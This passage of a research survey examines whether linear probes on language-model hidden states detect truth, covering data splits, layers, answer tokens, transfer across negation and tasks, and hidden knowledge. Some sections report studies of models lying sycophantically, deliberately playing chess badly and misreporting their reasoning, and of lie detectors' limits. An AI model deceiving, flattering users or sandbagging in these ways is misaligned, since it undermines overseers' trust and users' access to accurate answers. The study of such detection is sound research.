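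How Li and colleagues split the data matters more. They describe a random split of the pairs and do not say that they kept all answers to a question on the same side. If they split the pairs individually, a validation answer would have about five other answers to the same question in the training set, often including close paraphrases with the same label. A probe could then score well by recognising familiar answers. One head outputs only 128 numbers, which limits how much its probe can memorise about 817 questions. The joint probe had 131,072 inputs and about 4,700 training pairs, so it could memorise much more. Li and colleagues did split by question when they tested the intervention.

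The probe may also be relying on surface features of the answers. Namjoo and colleagues found that word counts, negations and similar cues are enough to reach 69% accuracy on a later two-option version of TruthfulQA. The probe's 83.3% is well above that, though the two figures come from different sets of answers. Li and colleagues also report a 40-point gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's own answers, but this comparison has problems too.

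### Layers and components

Truth probes rarely work best on the last layer. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with the 32-layer LLaMA 2, accuracy was highest in the middle and fell steadily after that:

| Layer | Average accuracy on the held-out topic |
|---|---|
| 16 | 83.0% |
| 20 | 80.6% |
| 24 | 76.2% |
| 28 | 73.2% |
| 32 | 71.1% |

For OPT, the probe worked best at a later layer, layer 20. On sentences OPT wrote, layer 28 was best, and Azaria and Mitchell could not explain why. Li and colleagues found the most informative heads in early to middle layers, and Burns and colleagues found that CCS worked better in the middle of two of their models than at the end.

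*Layer by Layer* compared other tasks and found that the best layer was often near the middle for them too, even in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Exact layer numbers are hard to compare between studies because, as *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes, some researchers score a probe, others compare whole layers, and others measure geometric properties such as curvature.

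Li and colleagues probed only attention heads, so their results cannot show whether heads carry more information about truth than MLP layers do. *InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in LLaMA 2 7B by training a network to predict from internal states whether an answer would be correct. Attention outputs mattered more when the answer depended on a supplied text, as in reading comprehension, while MLP outputs mattered more for factual questions. This fits the view that MLP layers act as lookup tables for facts and attention gathers information from the context.

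However, the comparison depends on the classifier. Beigi and colleagues used convolutional and transformer networks that take all layers as input, and trained them with a method that pulls the representations of correct answers together and pushes them away from those of wrong ones. Without that method, the convolutional network's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, dropped from 75.1% to 62.7%. Their results therefore partly reflect how well a powerful classifier can combine the states, and a linear probe might rank the components differently.

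### The tokens that carry the answer

Marks and Tegmark chose by experiment which token position to probe. They ran a model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada", saved its hidden states, and copied them one at a time into a run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The model's verdict moved towards "true" when the copied state came from the city's name, from the end of the statement and its full stop, or from the final position, where the model gives its verdict. The end of the statement seemed the most likely place for a summary of whether the statement is true.

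In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four Mistral and Llama models answer questions from ten datasets in replies of any length, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Because the end of a reply may be far from the answer itself, they compared probes at several positions. These included the "exact answer tokens", the words whose replacement would change whether the answer is right. In a reply beginning "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". A second model located these words.

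The probes' performance was high straight after the question, declined as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again slightly near the end. Middle to late layers usually worked best. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the AUROC on three of the datasets was:

| Score | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best output baseline | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
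| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Probing the right token instead of the last one adds 10 to 18 points, so earlier studies that used the last token of a long reply probably underestimated what a probe can find. The output baselines often improved too when Orgad and colleagues computed them on the exact answer. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, the best baseline scored 0.79, close to the probe's 0.83.

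The question-only probe in the second row of the table cannot assess the answer, yet it reaches 0.82 on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes. Much of the exact-answer probe's advantage on Winobias may therefore come from recognising the kind of sentence that the model tends to get wrong.

### Transfer and choosing among answers

If models represented truth the same way everywhere, a probe trained on one dataset should work on the others. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the rest. Most probes scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat a baseline that uses only the model's output scores and needs no training. The measure was also lenient, because it counted a probe that ranked answers in exactly the wrong order as a success.

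Probes transferred better between tasks that call for similar skills, such as from one fact-recall dataset to another or from one common-sense reasoning dataset to another. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode truthfulness in several skill-specific ways. Some results don't fit that account. For example, probes transferred from TriviaQA to mathematics, but less well in the other direction. Truth probes have also failed on new data well beyond these ten datasets.

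To see how a model's errors differ, researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes on the hidden states of a single answer could predict that the model would give many different answers, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90. They were much worse at identifying questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67. Consistent errors are apparently much harder to detect from hidden states than guesses, which limits how useful these probes are for the most misleading mistakes.

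The experiment closest to a test of unexpressed knowledge used the same 30 samples. Orgad and colleagues let the probe choose the answer it scored highest, and compared its choice with greedy decoding, a random sample and the most frequent answer. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the probe's choice, because all the candidates answer the same question. The probe's choices were more accurate overall on TriviaQA, Winobias and Math. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including those where right and wrong answers were about equally common and those where the model usually gave one wrong answer but sometimes the right one.

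The largest gains are somewhat inflated because they come from questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A majority vote is bound to fail on these questions, so any rule that sometimes favours a rarer answer will look good. The overall improvement is better evidence because it also counts questions on which the probe could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even that comparison is uneven, since only the probe had learned from labelled answers to the same kind of task.

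### Two routes to the same score

A probe could detect a wrong answer from how the answer relates to the question or from signs in the answer alone. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. They blocked later tokens from attending to the question's key words in every layer up to the one they were probing. They called an example question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not.

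Two further tests supported the division between question-anchored and answer-anchored examples. Replacing the question's subject with one from another question changed the probe's prediction much more often for question-anchored examples. Deleting the question and running the model on its answer alone also changed the probe's scores substantially for question-anchored examples, but very little for answer-anchored ones. The second test adds less evidence than the first because deleting the question is similar to blocking attention to it.

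The model also answered question-anchored examples correctly more often than the others, and they tended to concern better-known people and things. Where the model knew less, the probe relied on the answer. A truth probe may therefore succeed partly by recognising what a guess looks like. It could still be using factual knowledge, because free-form answers often restate the question. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the reply names Columbia and then mentions the South Carolina State House, which is enough to check the claim without the question.

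Luo and colleagues used this distinction to train one probe for each route and a third to weigh them, which raised the AUROC for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 0.70 to 0.75. Strengthening or weakening the attention from the answer to the question, depending on the predicted route, brought it to 0.79. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, an ordinary probe on Mistral 7B reached 0.874, only slightly above the 0.871 achieved by using the lowest token score in the output.

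### A third category

All the probes described so far place every statement somewhere between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is wrong for statements about which a model has no information. Such a statement may get a confident score because a two-way probe has no third category for it. They also object to treating human labels as a record of what the model has learned, since the city mentioned in a statement may never have appeared in its training data. Finally, they object to assuming that the last token always carries the signal.

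Their own probe processes every token in a statement and identifies the few that matter. It combines the scores of three linear classifiers, for true, false and neither, into probabilities. They then apply conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that returns more than one label when the evidence is unclear. They used invented names for the "neither" statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The other statements were about real cities, medicines and word meanings.

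Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even when allowed to abstain. The three-way probe did better and transferred better between topics. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted hidden states along its "true" direction, the probability of correct words rose relative to random ones, with a standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the mean-difference direction.

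There are strong methodological reasons for a third category, but the invented names make the result harder to interpret. A classifier can separate "Staakess" from "Riga" by detecting a string the model has never seen. In practice, a model more often lacks a particular fact about a city it does know, and detecting that is a different task. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these invented stand-ins need further validation.

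They also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites, because their probe's "true" and "false" directions were far from opposite. This doesn't follow, because the probe's directions can differ from exact opposites even when the model's encodings of truth and falsehood do not. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, −1), where the second coordinate measures familiarity. The mean-difference direction that separates true statements from the other two groups is (1.5, 0.5), and the one for false statements is (−1.5, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Both directions have to point away from the invented statements, so they share a component even in a perfectly symmetrical model.

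### Decodable truth and unexpressed knowledge

There is good evidence that truth is linearly decodable for simple factual statements. The result holds for new topics and negated statements, and after controlling for probable text, at least in the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested. However, their statements were all uncontroversial, so the probes might equally be tracking what is commonly believed. TruthfulQA, which covers questions where the truth differs from popular belief, could help separate the two, but the data split in the best-known result on it is uncertain, and the answers differ in style.

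High accuracy on such statements is also weak evidence that a model knows more than it expresses. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose facts that their models were very likely to know. A model whose hidden states mark "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" as false would probably also call it false if asked, so a probe could score 100% on such sentences without revealing any knowledge missing from the model's answers. Evidence of unexpressed knowledge has to come from questions that the model answers incorrectly, with the probe and the model's output both used to score the same candidate answers.

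## Whether truth probes work outside their training data

A probe should keep working when the topic, wording or kind of falsehood changes if it has found how the model represents truth, but not if it relies on another property such as familiarity. Transfer also matters in practice because people have little need for a probe on questions they can already label.

Researchers test whether truth probes work outside their training data in two ways. Some train a probe on one set of statements and apply it unchanged to another to see whether it still works. Others train a new probe on the second set to see whether the model's hidden states still separate true statements from false ones. A new probe can succeed even when the original fails.

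### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes and tested them on negated versions of the same kind of statement. A probe that detects truth should stay accurate when "not" is added to a sentence, but accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

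A probe that detects whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France, would classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained a probe on plain statements about cities at each of the model's 32 layers and tested it on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both plain and negated statements. At layer 7, a direction that flips under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and a direction that stays the same explained about 9%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction explained more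 than the one that flips.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* blames the model more than the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports a test of eight Llama models, with four types of probe trained on plain statements about six topics and tested on the negated versions. Transfer improved with the model's general capability:

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
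| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. It also used activations from only one layer per model, the twelfth or thirteenth in all but the 70B models. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced at around these layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so a later layer might have given better results for the smaller models.

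Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the negated statements. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small neural network separated true from false negated statements as well as it did plain ones. The information was therefore present in the model, and the older probes had extracted it in a way that depended on the sentence being affirmative. Those probes do fail on negation, but the failure seems largely avoidable with a capable model and a suitable layer.

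### New wordings and languages

Haller and colleagues also altered statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated the text into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, more than 2,000 probes in total across ten models and four datasets. They measured how far each version was from ordinary text by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the words low probability.

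On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as the statements' perplexity rose. Translating the statements lowered it even more, although this hardly changed their perplexity. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Using a larger model did not help, since Llama 3.1 70B was the least robust of the models tested and Gemma 3 4B was the most robust.

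Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to familiar phrasing. Another possibility is that the alterations sometimes prevented the model from understanding the statement, for example when a typo made a city's name unrecognisable. P(True) declined faster than the probes on these statements, so the hidden states kept more usable information than the output. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on the altered statements, while P(True) had only six examples in the prompt.

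*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) reports much better transfer to Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type. Singh had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions about supplied passages, and trained probes on the English or Hindi answers to predict whether an answer was faithful to the passage. On Hinglish, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.876 to 0.991. This was at most 0.046 lower than the AUROC of probes trained on Hinglish itself in eleven of twelve conditions, and 0.086 lower in the other.

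These figures probably overstate how well a truth signal transfers. Singh made the Hinglish by replacing content words in Hindi text with English ones, aiming to replace 40%, so a probe trained on Hindi was tested on sentences with the same grammar and many of the same words. Probes trained on English transferred less well in every case. The classes were also very uneven, with only 17 faithful answers among Mistral's 2,242 in Hindi. An answer counted as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so a correct reply in the wrong language could count as a hallucination, and a probe could easily detect the language. Probes that read the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, still reached 0.876 to 0.953, so much of what they detected must have concerned the question.

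### Plausible errors

Many of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements were absurd, such as the claim that zebras fly. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, replaced them with false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. They kept only facts that the model seemed to know, judging by the low perplexity of the true version.

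On the new statements, the original probe was 74% accurate at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, and a probe trained on them reached 77%. Both are below the 83% that Servedio and colleagues measured on the original set. The drop was uneven, with the retrained probe scoring 93% on cities but only 63% on animals. Plausible falsehoods are harder to detect, but overall the probes still did far better than guessing.

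The probes did much worse on answers the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers each to a set of TriviaQA questions and kept the questions the model got right about half the time. They trained probes on answers to questions from all but one quiz website and tested them on the remaining one. The best average accuracy was 59% for Llama 2 7B and 58% for OPT-6.7b.

The probes had trained on answers of the same kind, so a change of data doesn't explain this result. The selection of questions explains some of it. The model is right about half the time on each of these questions, so recognising hard questions doesn't help a probe. But the probes also read the last token of each answer, and Orgad and colleagues found that reading the exact answer words works considerably better. A probe that read those words may therefore score above 59%.

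Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined more elaborate detectors. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, they traced much of the leading method's performance to a spurious correlation in the data. Once they controlled for it, the method did no better than supervised linear probes. All the methods they analysed performed close to chance on new kinds of data.

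### New tasks

Azizian and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model had answered questions correctly, using seven datasets that cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and two others gave similar results. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets, but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or mathematics datasets.

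The probes' directions also differed. For most pairs of tasks the cosine similarity was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Azizian and colleagues call such pairs near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a value of 0.3 would be evidence that two probes have something in common.

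Azizian and colleagues' other experiments are stronger evidence of a difference between tasks. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They then looked for the best combination of the six other tasks' directions, which also did worse than the task's own probe. A more complex network that could send different inputs to different probes gave no improvement.

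The researchers also tried to make the probes safe to use on an unfamiliar task by capping the share of wrong answers they accepted at 30%. Without any adjustment, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but the figure varied widely between tasks and runs, and its 80th percentile was 69%. The most cautious adjustment reduced the average to 9%, but it also cut the share of right answers the probes recognised from 52% to 24%.

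Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared mean-difference directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found even lower cosine similarities, below 0.15, and interpret this as a separation between different notions of a correct answer. But they estimated each direction from only fifty questions, and the resulting noise pushes cosines towards zero. A probe trained on TruthfulQA may also partly detect unfamiliar answers, so its direction could differ from the others even if the model represented truth in a single way.

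*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports more encouraging results. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering and on text that depended on a supplied passage. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. On TriviaQA, using a probe to filter answers sampled from Llama 3.1 8B raised the share that were correct from 55% to 64%. The probe accepted 80% of the sampled answers, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected ones were correct.

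A difference in training data may explain why Azizian and colleagues found so much less transfer. Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of a statement a model reads from the correctness of an answer it writes. Probes trained on a model's own answers can learn signs that a question is difficult, and those signs may differ between biology and arithmetic. Probes trained on balanced pairs of simple statements have fewer such signs to learn.

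### Difficulty and instructions

How well a probe transfers also depends on how much work it takes to judge a statement. Poulis and colleagues used the same facts about cities in tasks of increasing complexity. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Boston is in the United States" transferred to negated statements and to pairs of statements joined by "and". It did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five city names.

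Even probes trained on the five-city task reached an AUROC of only about 0.75, compared with nearly 1 on the two-city version. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, a model can check each one separately, while a longer list requires it to count. Similarly, a probe trained on arithmetic problems with two operations scored about 0.65 on problems with three.

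These failures do not show that a model represents truth differently in harder tasks. If the model cannot count the German cities on a list, it has no correct judgment about the count for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues leave comparing probes with the model's own performance to future work, and without that comparison we cannot tell whether the correct judgment is missing or just hard to read.

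Placing "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the probe directions. They had little similarity to those found without an instruction, although different wordings of the instruction led to similar directions. Probes trained on arithmetic classified simple statements about cities almost perfectly with the instruction but transferred poorly without it. The question may lead the model to represent its judgements on different subjects in a similar way. The probe could then be detecting the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to give, which might be wrong.

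### Five types of truth and two types of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconcile these results by proposing that a model has truth directions of varying generality, some useful in almost every domain and others in only one. A probe trained on one domain may combine several of these directions, so its failure in other domains would not prove that no general direction exists.

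They assembled statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
- ethical, where the model labels an action as wrong or not wrong

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote the first four sets, with about 1,200 statements each. The researchers removed poor or ambiguous statements. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

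Ying and colleagues added two types of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama 3.3 70B Instruct a science or mathematics question and treated its answer as its belief. They then repeated the question with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer, and counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. In the honest comparison, the expert favoured the model's original answer.

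In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because these statements went against the user's request.

Probes trained on any of the five types of truth transferred well to the others and to some earlier tests in which models lie to reach a goal, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each, roughly matching the best separate probe for that domain. Ying and colleagues say this confirms that domain-general truth directions exist.

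The labels in the expectation-inverted set reverse truth, so a perfect detector of factual truth would rank the examples in exactly the wrong order and have an AUROC of 0. A probe that works on both this set and ordinary statements must score true statements high in the ordinary data and low in this set. The joint probe therefore cannot be detecting factual truth alone. It may be detecting something closer to whether a statement fits what the user asked for.

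The sycophancy result is harder to dismiss. Ying and colleagues got much the same result when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so that every switch was from a true answer to a false one. Difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the questions are harder than a statement about triangles and the model's reply names only the letter of an option, which may make its truth harder to decode. In the base version of the 70B model, before the training that turns it into a chat assistant, factual probes reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying, but a comparable probe reached only 0.62 in the chat version. The 8B model showed a similar drop, from 0.74 to 0.59.

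### Measuring whether two probes agree

Ying and colleagues also show why ordinary cosine similarity can be misleading. Hidden states in the 70B model have 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all their variation in this data lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along directions in which the data hardly varies, and this has almost no effect on their scores. The paper therefore weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

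cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Suppose the first two coordinates of a hidden state are unrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) look nearly opposite, with an ordinary cosine of −0.92. But their weighted similarity is above 0.99, because both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first coordinate.

Across pairs of domains, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, and ordinary cosine explained 56%. This weakens arguments that use low cosines as evidence of separate truth directions, including the one by Azizian and colleagues. It is less helpful for explaining why transfer succeeds or fails, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores correlate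 strongly with it will also do well.

### Two readings of the failures

The failures may mean that models have no general truth direction, only separate ones for different tasks. They may also mean that a general direction exists but narrow training sets do not isolate it. The success of a joint probe is consistent with both explanations.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. In one domain, true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). In another, they lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on either domain scores every statement in the other as zero, so its transfer AUROC is 0.5. Yet the direction (1, 1) classifies both domains perfectly, even though they share no representation of truth. In practice, Azizian and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes, and that adding up the separate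 probes' weights worked about as well.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction might be a sum of this kind. In their steering experiment, most of the domain-specific directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while the general one did slight harm. They also erased the information that linear probes use for one type of truth and trained new probes on what remained. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains, but transferred to only some of the others. This rules out a single shared direction as the only way the model encodes truth, but leaves open whether one exists alongside other directions.

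A better test would leave one kind of falsehood out of the training data and gradually add other kinds. If a general direction exists, the probe should keep getting better at judging the excluded kind, because features specific to one kind will tend to average out, making the general direction easier to find. If there are only separate directions, adding kinds should help only with falsehoods that resemble those in the training set. The excluded examples should be no harder to judge than the rest, and the model should be shown to know the answers, so that a failure can't be explained by hard examples or missing knowledge.

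Evidence is mixed on whether training probes on more datasets makes them work on new data. Ying and colleagues report that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Azizian and colleagues' probes trained on six tasks still failed on the seventh, but six may be too few. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues doesn't answer this question, because its training data included both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

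Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, came closer to the needed experiment, although they fine-tuned whole models instead of training probes. They got open models to lie in 12 settings, such as deliberately playing chess badly or giving a false account of their reasoning. They trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, using half the types of lie, and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Adding more varied training data did not help. Training tended to transfer between superficially similar lies, such as denials of different abilities. The labels were uncertain, since a review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

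The second reading has better support for simple factual statements. Probes on capable models transfer across topics, negation and several types of truth, which would be surprising if each had an unrelated direction. No study here has shown that a probe can detect lies told under social pressure without training on similar examples. A low score from a factual probe is therefore a reasonable warning about a simple claim, but a high score doesn't rule out that the model is just agreeing with its user.

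## Scoring the same answers from inside and from the output

To find knowledge that a model doesn't express, researchers have to score the same candidate answers twice, once from the hidden states and once from the output, and see which score ranks right answers above wrong ones more often. The best-known early estimate of the difference, 40 percentage points, did not come from such a comparison.

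### The 40-point gap

Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Li and colleagues credit Saunders and colleagues (2022) with the term "generation-discrimination gap" for the difference between how well a model does the two. Li and colleagues use a similar gap to define what it means for a network to know an answer it doesn't give. They subtract the accuracy of the model's own answers from the accuracy of a probe, and report a gap of 40 points for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA.

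It is unclear which scores produce the 40-point difference. The best probe on a single attention head reached 83.3% accuracy. Without intervention, 31.6% of the model's written answers were truthful, its true\*informative score was 30.5%, and its multiple-choice accuracy was 25.7%. These scores are about 52, 53 and 58 points below the probe's accuracy.

A more serious problem is that the probe and the model did different tasks. Li and colleagues describe probe accuracy as the accuracy of selecting an answer, but in their experiment the probe judged one question-answer pair at a time. A coin toss gets half of these judgements right, and always saying "false" gets 56%. The multiple-choice score counts a success only when the model gives a true answer a higher probability than every false one. There are about four false answers, so guessing succeeds about 20% of the time. A probe and a model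 that both guessed would therefore differ by 30 points or more. When the model writes its own answers, there is no comparable guessing rate. It has to come up with an answer, while the probe only judges answers that people wrote.

Some of the gap would probably remain in a fairer comparison. Suppose the probe's scores for true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width. A probe that judges 83.3% of single answers correctly would then pick the one true answer out of five about 77% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the model. But the probe had also learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers, and the benchmark's questions were written to make false answers likely. The 40-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how much models know in general.

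### Defining knowledge by ranking

Gekhman and colleagues designed a definition of knowledge that applies equally to hidden states and outputs. They start from a scoring function S(q, a), which uses some information from the model to give a number to answer a for question q. They then pair every right answer to the question with every plausible wrong one:

K_q = (pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (all pairs)

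A plausible wrong answer is the same type of thing as the right one, such as another city when the answer is Paris. Different wordings count as separate answers, because a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City". The score K for a fact is the average of K_q over different phrasings of the question. A stricter score, K\*, is 1 if K is 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of facts for which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one in every pair.

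K is like an AUROC calculated within a single question, except that a tie scores zero instead of half a point. K also doesn't depend on a single reply, which can change with the phrasing or the decoding method. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can produce a wrong answer even when a right one has a higher overall probability.

An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may use anything computed along the way. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score,

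average K of the internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance. One good probe is enough for the left-hand side. The right-hand side covers every possible external score, and nobody can test them all, so in practice a finding of hidden knowledge holds only relative to the output baselines tried.

Because S scores each answer separately, the definition also leaves out useful baselines such as lettered multiple choice, in which the model sees the alternatives together. It doesn't require knowledge of related facts either. A model could count as knowing that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that Paris is in France, a limitation Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge.

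### Building the candidate lists

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on Wikidata, and asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four relations because each has a single clear answer that is hard to guess. A capital city would be easier to guess than a spouse, because there are only about 200 capitals and a spouse could be almost anyone.

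For each of about 1,700 test questions, the researchers took one greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. A language model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The wrong answers came from the model itself so that they would be tempting, since random wrong answers would be easy to reject. For 64% of questions on average, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was right, because these had no wrong answers to rank against the right ones. To save computation, they used only one phrasing of each question.

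The internal score came from a linear probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained it mostly on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, because the model's hidden states were then likely to contain the relevant knowledge. The greedy answer was the right example, and a more randomly sampled answer was the wrong one. The right examples were therefore usually more probable, so the probe could have learned to detect probability. Using answer probability as a baseline guards against this, because a probe that had learned only to detect probability should do no better than that baseline.

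### The scores for the Volvo B58

These are Gemma's scores for the six candidate manufacturers of the Volvo B58, the bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine:

| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | Length-normalised probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
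| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers but below "BMW", and it ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them. P(True) moves "Volvo Buses" into a tie for first place with "BMW Group", and the tied pair gets no credit. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

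The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but its scores are low. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six answers, and "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". The comparison also depends on having the full list of candidates. With only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have ranked the answers correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues present this as a real case of a model encoding knowledge it fails to express. But one question is not enough to establish what the probe detects. Both right answers repeat a word from the question and none of the wrong ones do, so a rule that favoured such repetition would also score 8/8.

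### The size of the gap

In all twelve comparisons, covering three models and four relations, the probe had a higher average K than all three output baselines, and the differences were statistically significant. The same was true of K\*. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output baseline, in relative terms, as when the share of pairs ranked correctly rises from 50% to 70%. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

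P(True) was the best output baseline in all twelve comparisons, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. For Llama, the probe beat the two measures of answer probability by considerably more than it beat P(True). Llama could evidently recognise many answers that it was unlikely to produce. Under the definition, this knowledge doesn't count as hidden, because asking the model whether the answers are correct reveals it.

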